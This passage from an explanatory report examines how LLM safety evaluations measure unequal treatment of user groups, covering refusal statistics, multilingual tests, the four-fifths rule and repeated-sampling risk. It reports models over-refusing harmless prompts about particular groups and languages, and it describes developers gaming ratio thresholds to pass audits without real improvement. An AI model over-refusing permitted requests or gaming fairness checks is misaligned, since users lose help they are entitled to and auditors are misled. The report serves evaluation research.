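The largest recent study to use composition adjustment covers older, mostly small models. For *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected over 7.1 million answers from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They report 21 models, but their results table lists 22. Of these, 17 have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and none is newer than early 2025. All the prompts were in English.

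The study used four benchmarks. OR-Bench and XSTest contain many harmless prompts that look dangerous, ToxiGen has toxic and harmless statements about 13 groups, and BOLD consists of harmless sentence openings from Wikipedia. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The researchers used these labels to compute the rates of over-refusal and harmful compliance (unsafe answers to toxic prompts).

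Across the models, the two rates had a correlation of −0.032. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's tendency to refuse harmless prompts says essentially nothing about how it handles harmful ones. The extremes on OR-Bench support them:

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
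| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

But the near-zero correlation depends heavily on Airavata, an Indian model that did badly on both measures. Without it, the correlation in the published OR-Bench rates is about −0.38, so among the other models, stricter ones tended to help less with harmful requests. With so few models, this is only weak evidence of a trade-off, and Qwen's results show that a model can do well on both measures.

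For the group comparisons, the researchers define a gap, Δ, as a group's observed refusal rate minus its adjusted rate. A little algebra gives

Δ = (refusal rate on toxic prompts − refusal rate on harmless prompts) × (group's toxic share − overall toxic share),

where both refusal rates are for that group. Δ is therefore zero whenever a group has the same mix of prompts as the whole dataset, however unfairly the model treats it. The paper's method section correctly describes Δ as the part of a difference that comes from composition, but the caption of its results table reads a positive Δ as over-protection. In the invented example above, X has a Δ of +21.3 points although the model refuses prompts about X less often in both categories.

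On ToxiGen, the published values of Δ reach only 1.16 points because the dataset is almost evenly split between toxic and harmless prompts. Composition therefore explains little of the differences between groups there. Some of those differences may still come from wording, since the prompts differ from group to group. Khorramrouz and Levy rule out this explanation in their own study by using templates.

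Al Hasan and Biswas describe protection as highly uneven and weakest for disability, but most of the gaps in harmful compliance are tiny. Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.04% of toxic prompts about Muslims and 0.20% of those about women. The second rate is five times the first, but the difference is only 0.16 percentage points, or roughly 4 unsafe answers compared with 19 if half of each group's prompts are toxic. In 14 of the 22 models, the overall rate on ToxiGen was 0.05% or lower.

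Changing the judge can shift a measured rate by more than gaps of this size. When a second judge model scored the same answers, Llama-3.1-8B's overall harmful compliance rate rose from 0.11% to 1.12%, a change six times as large as the gap between Muslims and women. Across models, the two judges' harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.356, compared with 0.990 for over-refusal.

Airavata had a large gap between groups, giving unsafe answers to 8.99% of toxic prompts about people with mental disabilities and 2.58% of those about Asians. But its rate for physical disability, 3.95%, was slightly below its average, and no other model had a clear weakness on disability. In DeepSeek-R1-7B, the two disability groups had the lowest rates of all 13 groups. Women had the highest rate in four models. The data therefore don't support the paper's claim that models consistently fail to block attacks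 on disabled people.

The evidence of unequal over-refusal is stronger. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.52% of those about Latinos, compared with 8.61% of harmless prompts overall. These differences are dozens of times larger than the model's gaps in harmful compliance, and the two judges agree closely on this measure. The slightly older Llama-3-8B also refused a harmless prompt from a user expressing pride in being Jewish.

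### Refusals that never reach the judge

Many bias audits would miss this kind of difference because they discard refusals before scoring the answers. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) examined what this filtering removes. They asked three small models how they would feel about everyday situations, such as renting a room, involving Americans or North Koreans with various mental health conditions. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. When the questions asked for practical decisions, such as whether to give housing assistance, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. The other two models never refused.

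Putting the refusals back did not help. The researchers scored them with seven tools, including word lists and AI judges. Most of the tools that could tell biased answers from unbiased ones scored a polite refusal as unbiased, so including refusals made the models look less biased against North Koreans. One word list appeared to detect the gap, but only because it contains the word "can", which matched "I can't".

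A better judge of single answers would not fix this, because the inequality is in how often prompts about each group are refused, and "I can't assist with that request" reads the same whichever nationality the prompt mentions. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusal rates by group next to the bias scores of the remaining answers. Refusals also need to be counted carefully. Their first filter missed 20 refusals about North Koreans because Llama's output contained a curly apostrophe, which lowered the ratio between the two groups' refusal rates from 1.76 to 1.15.

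### The same requests in ten languages

Researchers have often found that models are less safe in low-resource languages, which have relatively little training text. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this with 315 harmful requests in ten languages. They ran 16 commercial models at up to four randomness settings each, which gave 61 configurations. They collected ten answers per prompt from each configuration, or 1.9 million answers in total.

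Of the 61 configurations, 22 were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages: all 16 for xAI's Grok, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. The Grok configurations gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Many GPT configurations were least safe in Swahili or Javanese, as expected.

A model can look safe in Bengali because it doesn't understand the request. Zhang and colleagues found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of Grok's answers, too few to explain the gap. When they repeated the test with a second set of prompts, 22 configurations were again least safe in English, this time out of 53, but the 22 now included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones. The reversal therefore occurs in more than one dataset, but which models show it depends partly on the prompts.

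The 22 configurations are also variants of a few models, so they provide less independent evidence than 22 separate models would. When the researchers used one configuration per model, 6 of 16 were least safe in English. For DeepSeek, which had a failure rate of only about 3% across all languages, the reversal probably depends on a few prompts.

English was also the least safe language in the pooled results. Grok accounted for more than a quarter of the configurations and had by far the highest failure rates, so it strongly influenced those results. The pooled ranking would mislead a user of GPT or Claude, because most configurations of those models were safer in English.

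To separate the possible causes of a failure, Zhang and colleagues extended item response theory, the exam-style model that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used to compare models' abilities. Their version is

probability of a safe answer = σ(a[(θ + δ) − (b + γ + τ)]).

As before, θ is the model's general safety, b is the prompt's difficulty and a is its discrimination. The new terms are δ, which adjusts the model's safety for a given language; γ, the general difficulty of that language; and τ, any extra difficulty that one prompt has in that language. A high τ can reveal a weakness on a particular request that the language's average hides. In Javanese, 44% of the prompts the team analysed this way were harder than in English even after allowing for the language's general difficulty, compared with 17% to 27% in most of the other languages.

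Some high values of τ came from translation errors in the test. One translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", and another turned drugging a drink into stealing it. Of 945 translations that native speakers rated, 40 were poor or unintelligible and another 66 had noticeable problems. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, so errors like these account for some outliers but not for the general pattern.

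The direction of the gap can also depend on the kind of harm. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that two models were generally a little safer in English than in other languages. On privacy, however, their rates of acceptable answers were about 8% and 14% lower in English than in the best-performing other language.

### Twelve Indic languages

For *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) wrote 500 prompts on subjects such as caste, religion and health, had native speakers translate them into 12 South Asian languages, and tested ten models. A GPT-4o judge labelled each answer safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. The labels matched across all the languages only 12.8% of the time.

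The models did not necessarily give an unsafe answer in any language on the other 87% of prompts. A prompt counts as consistent only if all twelve labels match. If each answer independently had an 84% chance of getting a prompt's usual label, all twelve would match on only about 12% of prompts. The labels also overlap, because the guidelines for human annotators count an appropriate refusal as safe but also provide a separate refusal label. A model that politely declined in every language could therefore appear inconsistent. The judge's errors add more mismatches, since its agreement with human annotators was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

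The paper's consistency scores for individual models are less alarming, ranging from 58.0% for Mistral-7B to 84.8% for Grok-3. But a consistent model can still be unsafe. Qwen 1.5's share of safe answers varied the least across languages, but it averaged only 4.55%.

Some of the inequality in IndicSafe is too large for label noise to explain. Mistral-7B refused 77 of the 125 harmless prompts in Punjabi (61.6%). Across the ten models, answers were more often refusals or ambiguous in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi, and more often safe in Hindi and Marathi. Several of these models were already old when the study appeared, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

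### Declaring an identity and sounding like one

Tests that state a user's identity in a biography don't show whether a model would react the same way to someone who only sounds like a member of the group. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared stated identity with dialect by asking models to complete about 2,200 harmless sentence openings from BOLD. In some runs, a biography introduced the user as a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, only the instruction was in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. A control used standard English and no biography.

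One of the two models, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused. The other, Google's Gemma-3-12B, produced these results:

| Condition | Refusal rate | Explicit refusals (number) |
|---|---|---|
| Declared Black | 28.9% | 7 |
| Declared White | 20.7% | 15 |
| Declared Singaporean | 18.8% | 6 |
| AAVE | 5.4% | 3 |
| Standard English, no biography | 4.5% | 5 |
| Singlish | 0.8% | 2 |

About 98% of the refusals were what Haq and Saldías call soft refusals, in which the model asked for the full prompt or more context instead of declining. A tester who counted only explicit refusals would find almost none and would conclude that Gemma refused White users about twice as often as Black users. With soft refusals included, Gemma's refusal rate was eight percentage points higher for Black users than for White users.

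Some of these replies may not be refusals, since asking for more context is a fairly natural response to half a sentence. But the sentence openings were the same in every condition, and a real need for context should not depend on the user's race. For 706 openings, Gemma gave a proper completion in at least one condition and refused in another.

Haq and Saldías call the low refusal rates for dialect a "dialect jailbreak". That is hard to accept for AAVE, which had a slightly higher refusal rate than the control, standard English without a biography. The large difference is between prompts with and without a biography, and even the White biography drew more than four times as many refusals as the control. The prompts were also harmless, so the study can't show whether dialect helps people obtain dangerous answers. And because the study used one synthetic instruction for each dialect, the Singlish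 result in particular could be due to that instruction's wording.

### Harm at the intersections

Breaking results down by language and then by education, say, can still miss people who are badly served because of the combination. Suppose four equally large groups of users have these failure rates:

| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a degree | 0% | 4% | 2% |
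| Without a degree | 4% | 0% | 2% |
| Both | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Breaking down results by language would show a 2% failure rate for both native and non-native speakers, and breaking them down by education would show 2% for users with and without a degree. Neither breakdown would show that all the failures affect only half the users.

Cancellation this exact is unlikely, but averaging can also dilute a high failure rate in a small intersection of groups. Suppose a tenth of non-native speakers have no degree, and the model fails them half the time and everyone else 1% of the time. The failure rate for non-native speakers as a whole is then 5.9%. A tester would see a problem but badly underestimate it for non-native speakers without a degree.

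Real models treat users with some combinations of attributes worse than either attribute alone would suggest. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found the largest drop in accuracy for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers. Country of origin made much less difference for highly educated users than for less educated ones.

However, a tester can't reliably work out the refusal rate for a combination of groups from the rates for each group. When Khorramrouz and Levy combined two groups that models often refused to demean, such as Mexicans and transgender men, the refusal rate usually fell between the two separate rates. But some combinations of a transgender identity with a nationality or religion that GPT-4o rarely refused to demean had a higher refusal rate than the transgender identity alone.

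Testing every combination is impractical. Khorramrouz and Levy's lists of 5 genders, 5 sexual orientations, 10 religions and 21 nationalities allow 5,250 four-way combinations. At 400 prompts each, the number they used for intersections, a full test would need 2.1 million prompts. In data from real users, many of these groups would be too small for a reliable rate. The researchers tested 24 combinations, chosen from the groups with the highest and lowest refusal rates. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it would miss combinations like those in the table above, where each attribute looks average on its own.

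## Ratio thresholds and the four-fifths rule

A tester who has measured a rate for each group still has to decide how large a gap should count as a problem. In 1978, US federal agencies adopted a simple threshold for employment decisions, called the four-fifths rule. An investigator divides each group's rate of favourable outcomes by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio, and looks more closely at any practice with a ratio below 0.8.

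The rule covers decisions such as hiring and promotion. No law applies it to how chatbots handle dangerous requests, so applying it to safety rates is an analogy. Safety researchers such as Al Hasan and Biswas, or Zhang and colleagues, compare groups' rates directly, without a four-fifths cut-off. The rule applies more directly when an employer uses a language model to screen job applicants.

### A screen for busy investigators

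Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the rule to guidelines that California issued in 1972. They found no official reason for the number 0.8, but an account from a meeting of the guidelines' authors describes it as a compromise between those who favoured a threshold of 70% and those who favoured 90%. According to the same account, the authors wanted a statistical test but knew that the state's enforcement staff couldn't carry one out, so they settled on simple division as a first step.

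Four federal agencies adopted the rule in August 1978, in the *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). One of them, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), enforces Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans job discrimination. The EEOC faced up to 80,000 investigations a year and needed a quick way to choose among them. If an employer's test had an adverse impact on a protected group, the agencies expected the employer to show that the test measured something the job required. Otherwise, they didn't ask for this evidence, which was expensive to produce.

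In a worked example the agencies later published, an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The impact ratios for the last three groups are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so the rule flags only the result for American Indians. The agencies added that the rule "is not intended as a legal definition". A smaller gap could still count as adverse impact if it was both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not count if the numbers were small or a recruitment drive had made the pool of applicants unusual.

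Courts give the ratio even less weight. In *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim describe how US courts handle claims of disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral practice has disadvantaged a protected group. The plaintiff must first show that the practice disproportionately screens out the group. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business, and the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. An impact ratio is relevant only to the first step, and even there judges usually prefer significance tests, which estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap that large.

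Raghavan and Kim cite *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a case that closely resembles the situation in safety testing. Nearly all police officers of every race passed a drug test, so the impact ratio was far above 0.8. But failures were significantly more common among Black officers, and a federal appeals court accepted this as sufficient initial evidence of disparate impact.

### Legal standing in late 2026

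The rule has lost much of its official support under the Trump administration, although the statute behind it hasn't changed. Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The EEOC's enforcement plan now concentrates on intentional discrimination, according to AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission of Affirmative Action*. (The rescission in that title concerns a separate set of guidelines.)

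In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the 1978 Guidelines' approach to disparate impact is inconsistent with Title VII. The opinion treats selection procedures as "presumptively job-related", which would make them much harder to challenge. Former agency leaders replied that the department's position conflicts with Supreme Court precedent, Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for federal hiring, removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations effective 31 July, according to the law firm NT Lakis.

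The EEOC plans to withdraw its own interpretive parts of the Guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the official timetable projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Other agencies could continue to apply the Guidelines.

Workers can still sue under the statute. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) argues that the statute's disparate-impact provisions protect people whom AI systems screen out. Burrows chaired the EEOC when it issued *Title VII and AI* (2023), which applied existing law to automated hiring tools. Raghavan and Kim note that the document also repeated that the four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb. Courts never treated the rule as the legal test,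 so withdrawing the Guidelines would probably affect which cases agencies choose more than how lawsuits are decided.

### What the rule permits when failures are rare

To apply the rule to a safety test, count an acceptable answer as the favourable outcome. The invented model B has a safe rate of 80.9% for its smaller user group and 99.9% for everyone else, so the impact ratio is

80.9 / 99.9 = 0.81

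and B passes. Its failure rates, 19.1% and 0.1%, differ by a factor of 191.

In general, if the model fails the best-served group at rate f, that group's safe rate is 1 − f. The rule then allows any other group a failure rate of up to

1 − 0.8(1 − f) = 0.2 + 0.8f.

| Failure rate, best-served group | Highest failure rate allowed for another group | Ratio of the two failure rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20.08% | 200.8 |
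| 1% | 20.8% | 20.8 |
| 5% | 24% | 4.8 |
| 20% | 36% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 60% | 1.2 |

A model can pass the four-fifths rule while failing one group on a fifth of requests, however safe it is for the best-served group. The rule therefore permits larger relative gaps in failure rates as the best-served group's failure rate falls. It is very lenient when safety rates are above 90%, as most published rates are.

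Raghavan and Kim show the same effect in hiring. An employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.75 and fails the four-fifths rule, while one that hires 90% and 73% has a ratio of 0.81 and passes. With 1,000 applicants from each group, the first employer hires 5 fewer Black applicants than white ones, and the second hires 170 fewer. Raghavan and Kim don't think the first employer is obviously the greater threat to equal opportunity.

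A tester could instead apply the four-fifths threshold to failures and flag any group whose failure rate is more than 1.25 times the lowest. This would catch model B, but it would also flag trivial differences. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's rates of unsafe answers to toxic prompts about women and about Muslims differ fivefold, but the ratio of its safe rates is 0.998. Airavata-7B's gap of over six points between people with mental disabilities and Asians is more serious. The ratio of its safe rates is 0.93, so it would pass the usual rule but fail the one based on failures.

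Watkins and Chen also note that the two ratios differ, and that legal scholars had recognized the problem by the late 1970s. However, they mistakenly give the ratio of failures as the reciprocal of the ratio of passes. For model B that reciprocal is only 1.23, while the actual ratio of failures is 191.

### How small samples change the verdict

An impact ratio doesn't show how many cases it is based on. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, which gives a ratio of 0.67. One firm has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has ten of each. The small firm hired three men and two women. If it had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would still be 0.67, but men would be the disadvantaged group. Even the large firm's result isn't conclusive, because a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten if the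 firm treated men and women alike.

Small safety tests can give false alarms in the same way. Suppose a model answers acceptably 90% of the time for each of two groups, and a tester sends ten prompts from each. The measured ratio will fall below 0.8 in about 11% of such tests.

Model B almost always passes if the tester reuses the same prompts, because it nearly always fails on the same ones. But if the tester draws 100 new prompts from the smaller group for each test, B's ratio will fall below 0.8 roughly a third of the time. Whether B passes then depends largely on which prompts the tester draws.

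### What a cut-off hides

The ratio also depends on where the tester places the line between a pass and a fail. Here are severity scores for ten answers to each of two groups:

- group X: 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5
- group Y: 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 10, 10

If the judge fails every answer that scores 5 or more, both groups have a pass rate of 80% and the impact ratio is 1. Yet group Y's passing and failing answers are both worse than group X's, and the mean severity is 1.4 for X and 5.2 for Y. If the judge fails every answer that scores 4 or more, X's pass rate stays at 80% and Y's falls to zero. If the judge fails only answers that score 6 or more, the pass rates are 100% for X and 80% for Y, and the ratio is exactly 0.8.

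Raghavan and Kim warn that under a narrow ratio test, an employer might choose the cut-off that equalizes selection rates, even where the tool's ranking strongly favours one group. That ranking can still do harm later, for example if a recruiter interviews people in order of score until somebody accepts the job. Some newer tools write free-text comments about candidates instead of scoring them, and no ratio of selection rates naturally applies to those comments.

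New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, fixes the cut-off in advance. It requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor computes impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these, using selection rates if the tool selects candidates, or the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample if it scores them. The law sets no minimum ratio, and Raghavan and Kim point out that an audit doesn't protect an employer from a later discrimination claim.

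A fixed cut-off is harder to manipulate, but employers rarely hire the top half of their applicants. Consider two groups of ten people (in hiring, a higher score is better):

- group P: five people score 90 and five score 49
- group Q: five people score 51 and five score 10

The median of all 20 scores is 50. Half of each group scored above it, so the audit would report a perfect ratio of 1. But if an employer interviewed the five highest scorers, none of them would be from group Q.

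The median would also be a poor cut-off for severity scores. When more than half of all answers are harmless, the median is 0, so the share of answers above it is the share with any harm, whether slight or grave. Comparing the groups' full score distributions avoids having to choose a cut-off.

### When a screen becomes a target

Watkins and Chen mainly object to how computer scientists have adapted the rule, an argument they developed from an earlier paper of the same title by Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022). In 2015, Feldman and colleagues published a fairness metric called "disparate impact", based on the four-fifths rule. Watkins and Chen find that it differs from the original regulation in several ways. The agencies had treated a low ratio as evidence that called for further inquiry, but under the metric, a low ratio is disparate impact by definition. The metric also extends the rule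 from employment to any yes-or-no outcome, and compares a minority group with the majority instead of with the group that has the highest rate.

Changing the comparison group can change whether a disparity is flagged. If a majority group succeeds 50% of the time and a minority group 80%, the original rule divides the majority's rate by the minority's and flags the resulting ratio of 0.63. The newer metric divides the minority's rate by the majority's, which gives 1.6, so it flags no disparity.

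Several software packages for checking the fairness of AI systems have adopted the threshold. Audit-AI wrongly described 0.8 as a legal requirement that the EEOC enforces. Aequitas applies a range of 0.8 to 1.25 to other measures as well, such as false positive rates. Watkins and Chen counted more than 600,000 downloads of such packages by February 2022, but over half were of Microsoft's Fairlearn, which recommends no threshold, so the total overstates how far the four-fifths rule had spread. Even so, they found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, didn't find one, and took 80% from IBM's package. They acknowledge that it is hard to show that the 2015 paper by Feldman and colleagues caused this spread, and that Feldman and colleagues had described their use of 0.8 as a notational convenience.

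Raghavan and Kim focus on what happens when developers use the ratio to build a model. Some training methods search for the most accurate model whose ratio is at least 0.8. Hiring-software companies often do something similar by hand. They test a model, remove the data that contributes to a gap, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. This may be an honest attempt to avoid discrimination, but a company can also do it to make lawsuits against it harder to win. Watkins and Chen cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

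A variant of model B illustrates the problem. Suppose its smaller group has a safe rate of 79% on 100 prompts and everyone else has 99.9%, so that the ratio is 0.79 and the model fails. The developer could pass by

- fixing a single failure in the smaller group
- adding five easy prompts from that group to the test
- letting the safe rate for everyone else fall to 98.7%.

Fixing one failure helps the group slightly, and adding easy prompts changes nothing for users. Letting the other rate fall makes the model worse, even though the model then satisfies the rule. If the smaller group sends a tenth of the requests, the overall failure rate rises from about 2.2% to 3.3%.

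Raghavan and Kim describe other ways to pass without making a model fairer. A hiring firm can add well-qualified members of a group to its test data. If the standard is statistical significance, the firm can use less data. A firm acting in good faith can also be wrong about its future applicants, so a model that passes in New York may fail in Atlanta.

The ratio also doesn't measure whether decisions are correct. A hiring tool that picks people at random treats all groups alike but is useless. A chatbot that helps with 90% of each group's dangerous requests likewise has an impact ratio of 1. Raghavan and Kim would keep ratio and significance tests in audits but add measures of accuracy for each group, including whether people with the same score go on to perform equally well. Developers can often check this before release, using past employees' records. It's much harder afterwards, because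 nobody observes how rejected applicants would have performed.

### The case for a simple ratio

The four-fifths rule is easy to apply because it requires only four counts and simple arithmetic, and companies would find it difficult to dispute the calculation. Raghavan and Kim also see benefits in comparing selection rates more generally. Such comparisons don't depend on records of past performance, which may be biased. If managers have underrated women for years, a tool that predicts managers' ratings can look accurate and still be unfair, but a gap in selection rates will remain visible. Developers can often find several models that are about equally accurate but have different gaps between groups, and a ratio test gives them a reason to look for the one with the smallest gap.

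The ratio also measures the size of a gap, while the result of a significance test depends on both the gap's size and the amount of data. Suppose a model's safe rates for two groups are 98.0% and 98.1%, each based on a million answers. A standard test would find the difference highly significant, but the impact ratio is 0.999 and few people would consider the gap important. This can happen in practice with large automated safety tests, such as the one by Zhang and colleagues.

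This defence is less convincing for safety rates, where the practical size of a gap usually depends on the failures. A limit on the difference in percentage points would be just as simple and would often work better. A five-point limit, for example, would flag model B and Airavata but not Llama-3.1-8B. It would still be arbitrary, and far too lenient for the gravest harms.

### Two résumé-screening studies from August 2026

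In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) show how much depends on the threshold in hiring, the rule's original field. They first reviewed how others report the fairness of AI hiring tools and found that 21 of 28 sets of results gave single figures with no estimate of variability. They then reanalysed a 2024 experiment in which Wilson and Caliskan added names typical of Black and white men and women to equally qualified résumés and asked language models to rank them for real job descriptions.

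Wilson and colleagues computed the impact ratio between Black and white men among the top 50 candidates in each scenario for one model, GritLM. The mean ratio was 0.763, but individual ratios ranged from 0.042 to 1. The ratio was below 0.8 in 55.41% of scenarios and below 0.666 in 20.72%. They based the lower threshold on a significance test, calculating that a split of 30 to 20 among the top 50 was the smallest that would be significant at the 5% level, which gives a ratio of about 0.666.

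That calculation is for 50 candidates in each group, and the threshold would change with the size of the pool. With 500 candidates in each group and 500 places, a split of 266 to 234, a ratio of 0.88, would already be significant. So a cut-off based on significance can be looser or stricter than four-fifths, depending on the amount of data.

Chance also accounts for some of the low ratios. If 50 men from each group competed for 50 places and a model ranked them at random, the ratio would fall below 0.8 about 32% of the time and below 0.666 less than 10% of the time. Larger pools competing for the same 50 places would raise both figures. The 55% figure therefore overstates how often bias was responsible. The direction of the results is stronger evidence of bias. In the original experiment, the models significantly preferred white names in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. The impact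 ratio does not show this direction because it divides the lower rate by the higher one, whichever group did worse.

Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, describe a case where every ratio passed but the rankings still changed. Most of the team works for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. They used language models to write 100 résumés for each of five jobs, and nine variants of each résumé with different signals of sex, age, place of residence, language and disability. A separate model ranked the candidates by how well they matched the job.

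The impact ratios for the nine variants were between 0.84 and 0.92, all above the threshold. But candidates moved an average of 4.3 to 5.3 places in a ranking of 100, depending on the variant. Only the variant that presented the candidates as older women with a disability exceeded the team's limit of five places. These figures come from a single run on data that the company hasn't published, and the team presents them as an illustration of the method.

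The study's impact ratio also differs from the one in the Guidelines. It measures how many of the original top ten candidates stay in the top ten after the change, so 0.84 means that 8 of the 50 places across the five jobs went to someone else. The team ranked each variant separately, so the "older women" competed only against one another and each shortlist contained exactly ten of them. The ordinary four-fifths ratio would therefore have been 1 however the model treated older women. If the model had lowered all their scores by the same amount, neither the rankings nor the study's impact ratio would have changed. Such a penalty would appear only in the average scores, which rose very slightly for this variant.

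## Prompts that fail only sometimes

Testers can compare groups only if they know which group each prompt belongs to, and many test sets don't record this. Running every prompt several times requires no group labels, and it shows whether a model's failures are concentrated in the same few prompts.

Repeated answers to a prompt differ because the software picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to the probabilities the model gives to every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 1 the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and at 0 it always picks the most likely token. The per-prompt failure probability p can therefore change with the temperature.

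Even temperature 0 doesn't make answers fully repeatable. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran each prompt five times at this setting. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical answers to 73.4% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B to only 17.6%. The variation probably comes from small rounding differences in the graphics chips.

### One answer or five

With one answer per prompt, models A and B look alike because each fails about 20 times in 1,000. Two answers per prompt are enough to tell them apart, and five show more clearly which prompts cause the failures.

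These are the expected numbers of prompts, out of 1,000, with each count of failures:

| Failures in five answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 904 | 975 |
| One | 92 | 5 |
| Two or three | 4 | 0.4 |
| Four or five | 0.0008 | 19.6 |

About 98% of B's bad prompts fail at least 80% of the time, while only about four of A's prompts fail more than once. The tester can then read B's 20 worst prompts and notice that they all come from the same group of users.

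A tester on a tight budget could rerun only the prompts that failed the first time. About 18 of B's would fail again, and probably none of A's. This requires 20 extra answers instead of 4,000, but it misses any prompt that fails only sometimes and happened to pass on the first try.

### How often real models change their answer

Larsen tested four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures, and Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label. Much of this variation was between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of prompts with mixed labels fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

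A prompt was unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. The unstable prompts were mostly about subjects where the harm is debatable. Of the 112 copyright prompts, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 prompts about self-harm.

Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the most common of the 20 labels on 92.5% of prompts, and the most common label among three answers matched it on 95.1%. But the most common label is a poor target for a safety test, because a prompt that gets a harmful answer 4 times in 20 can still have "refusal" as its most common label. If a prompt fails 5% of the time, all three answers will be safe in 86% of tests.

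### The chance of at least one failure in k tries

If a user sends the same prompt k times and the answers are independent, the chance that every answer is acceptable is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a prompt fails with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one failure in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When kp is well below 1, this chance is close to kp, so ten tries carry nearly ten times the risk of one. If a prompt fails on average once in 10,000 tries, then kp is 1 at 10,000 tries, and this chance is about 63%.

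Averaged over all 1,000 prompts, the chance of at least one failure is

| Tries per prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 11.3% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 64.0% |

B, the model with the dangerous weak spot, comes out far ahead because its failures are concentrated on a few prompts, and repeat failures on the same prompt don't raise the share. In ten tries at every prompt, both models produce 200 failures on average. A's are spread over about 183 prompts, mostly one each, while 190 of B's fall on its 20 bad prompts, nine or ten on each. Any uneven set of probabilities lowers the share in this way, because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p grows. For a given average p, the average chance of meeting a failure is therefore highest when all prompts are equally risky (a case of Jensen's inequality). A tester who put B's 2% failure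 rate into the formula would get A's 18.3%, six times B's actual share.

People who send B's bad prompts have a 95.1% chance of a failure on the first try and a 99.8% chance within two tries, compared with 4% within two for users of A. A persistent attacker with any other request would need about 690 tries for an even chance of success with B, but only 35 with A. Neither the average over one try nor the average over ten shows both facts, so a tester needs the failure probability for each prompt.

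The formula also assumes that p is the same on every try. The odds may change if a user rewords the request or asks again in the same conversation, where the model's earlier refusal is part of its input. A company may also block an account after several attempts.

### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

Electronics makers expose components to heat and vibration so that faults show up sooner. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) applies this idea to language models by sending each prompt many times at several temperatures. The paper tested four models (GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B) on 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the AIR-BENCH 2024 benchmark. GPT-4o mini judged the responses.

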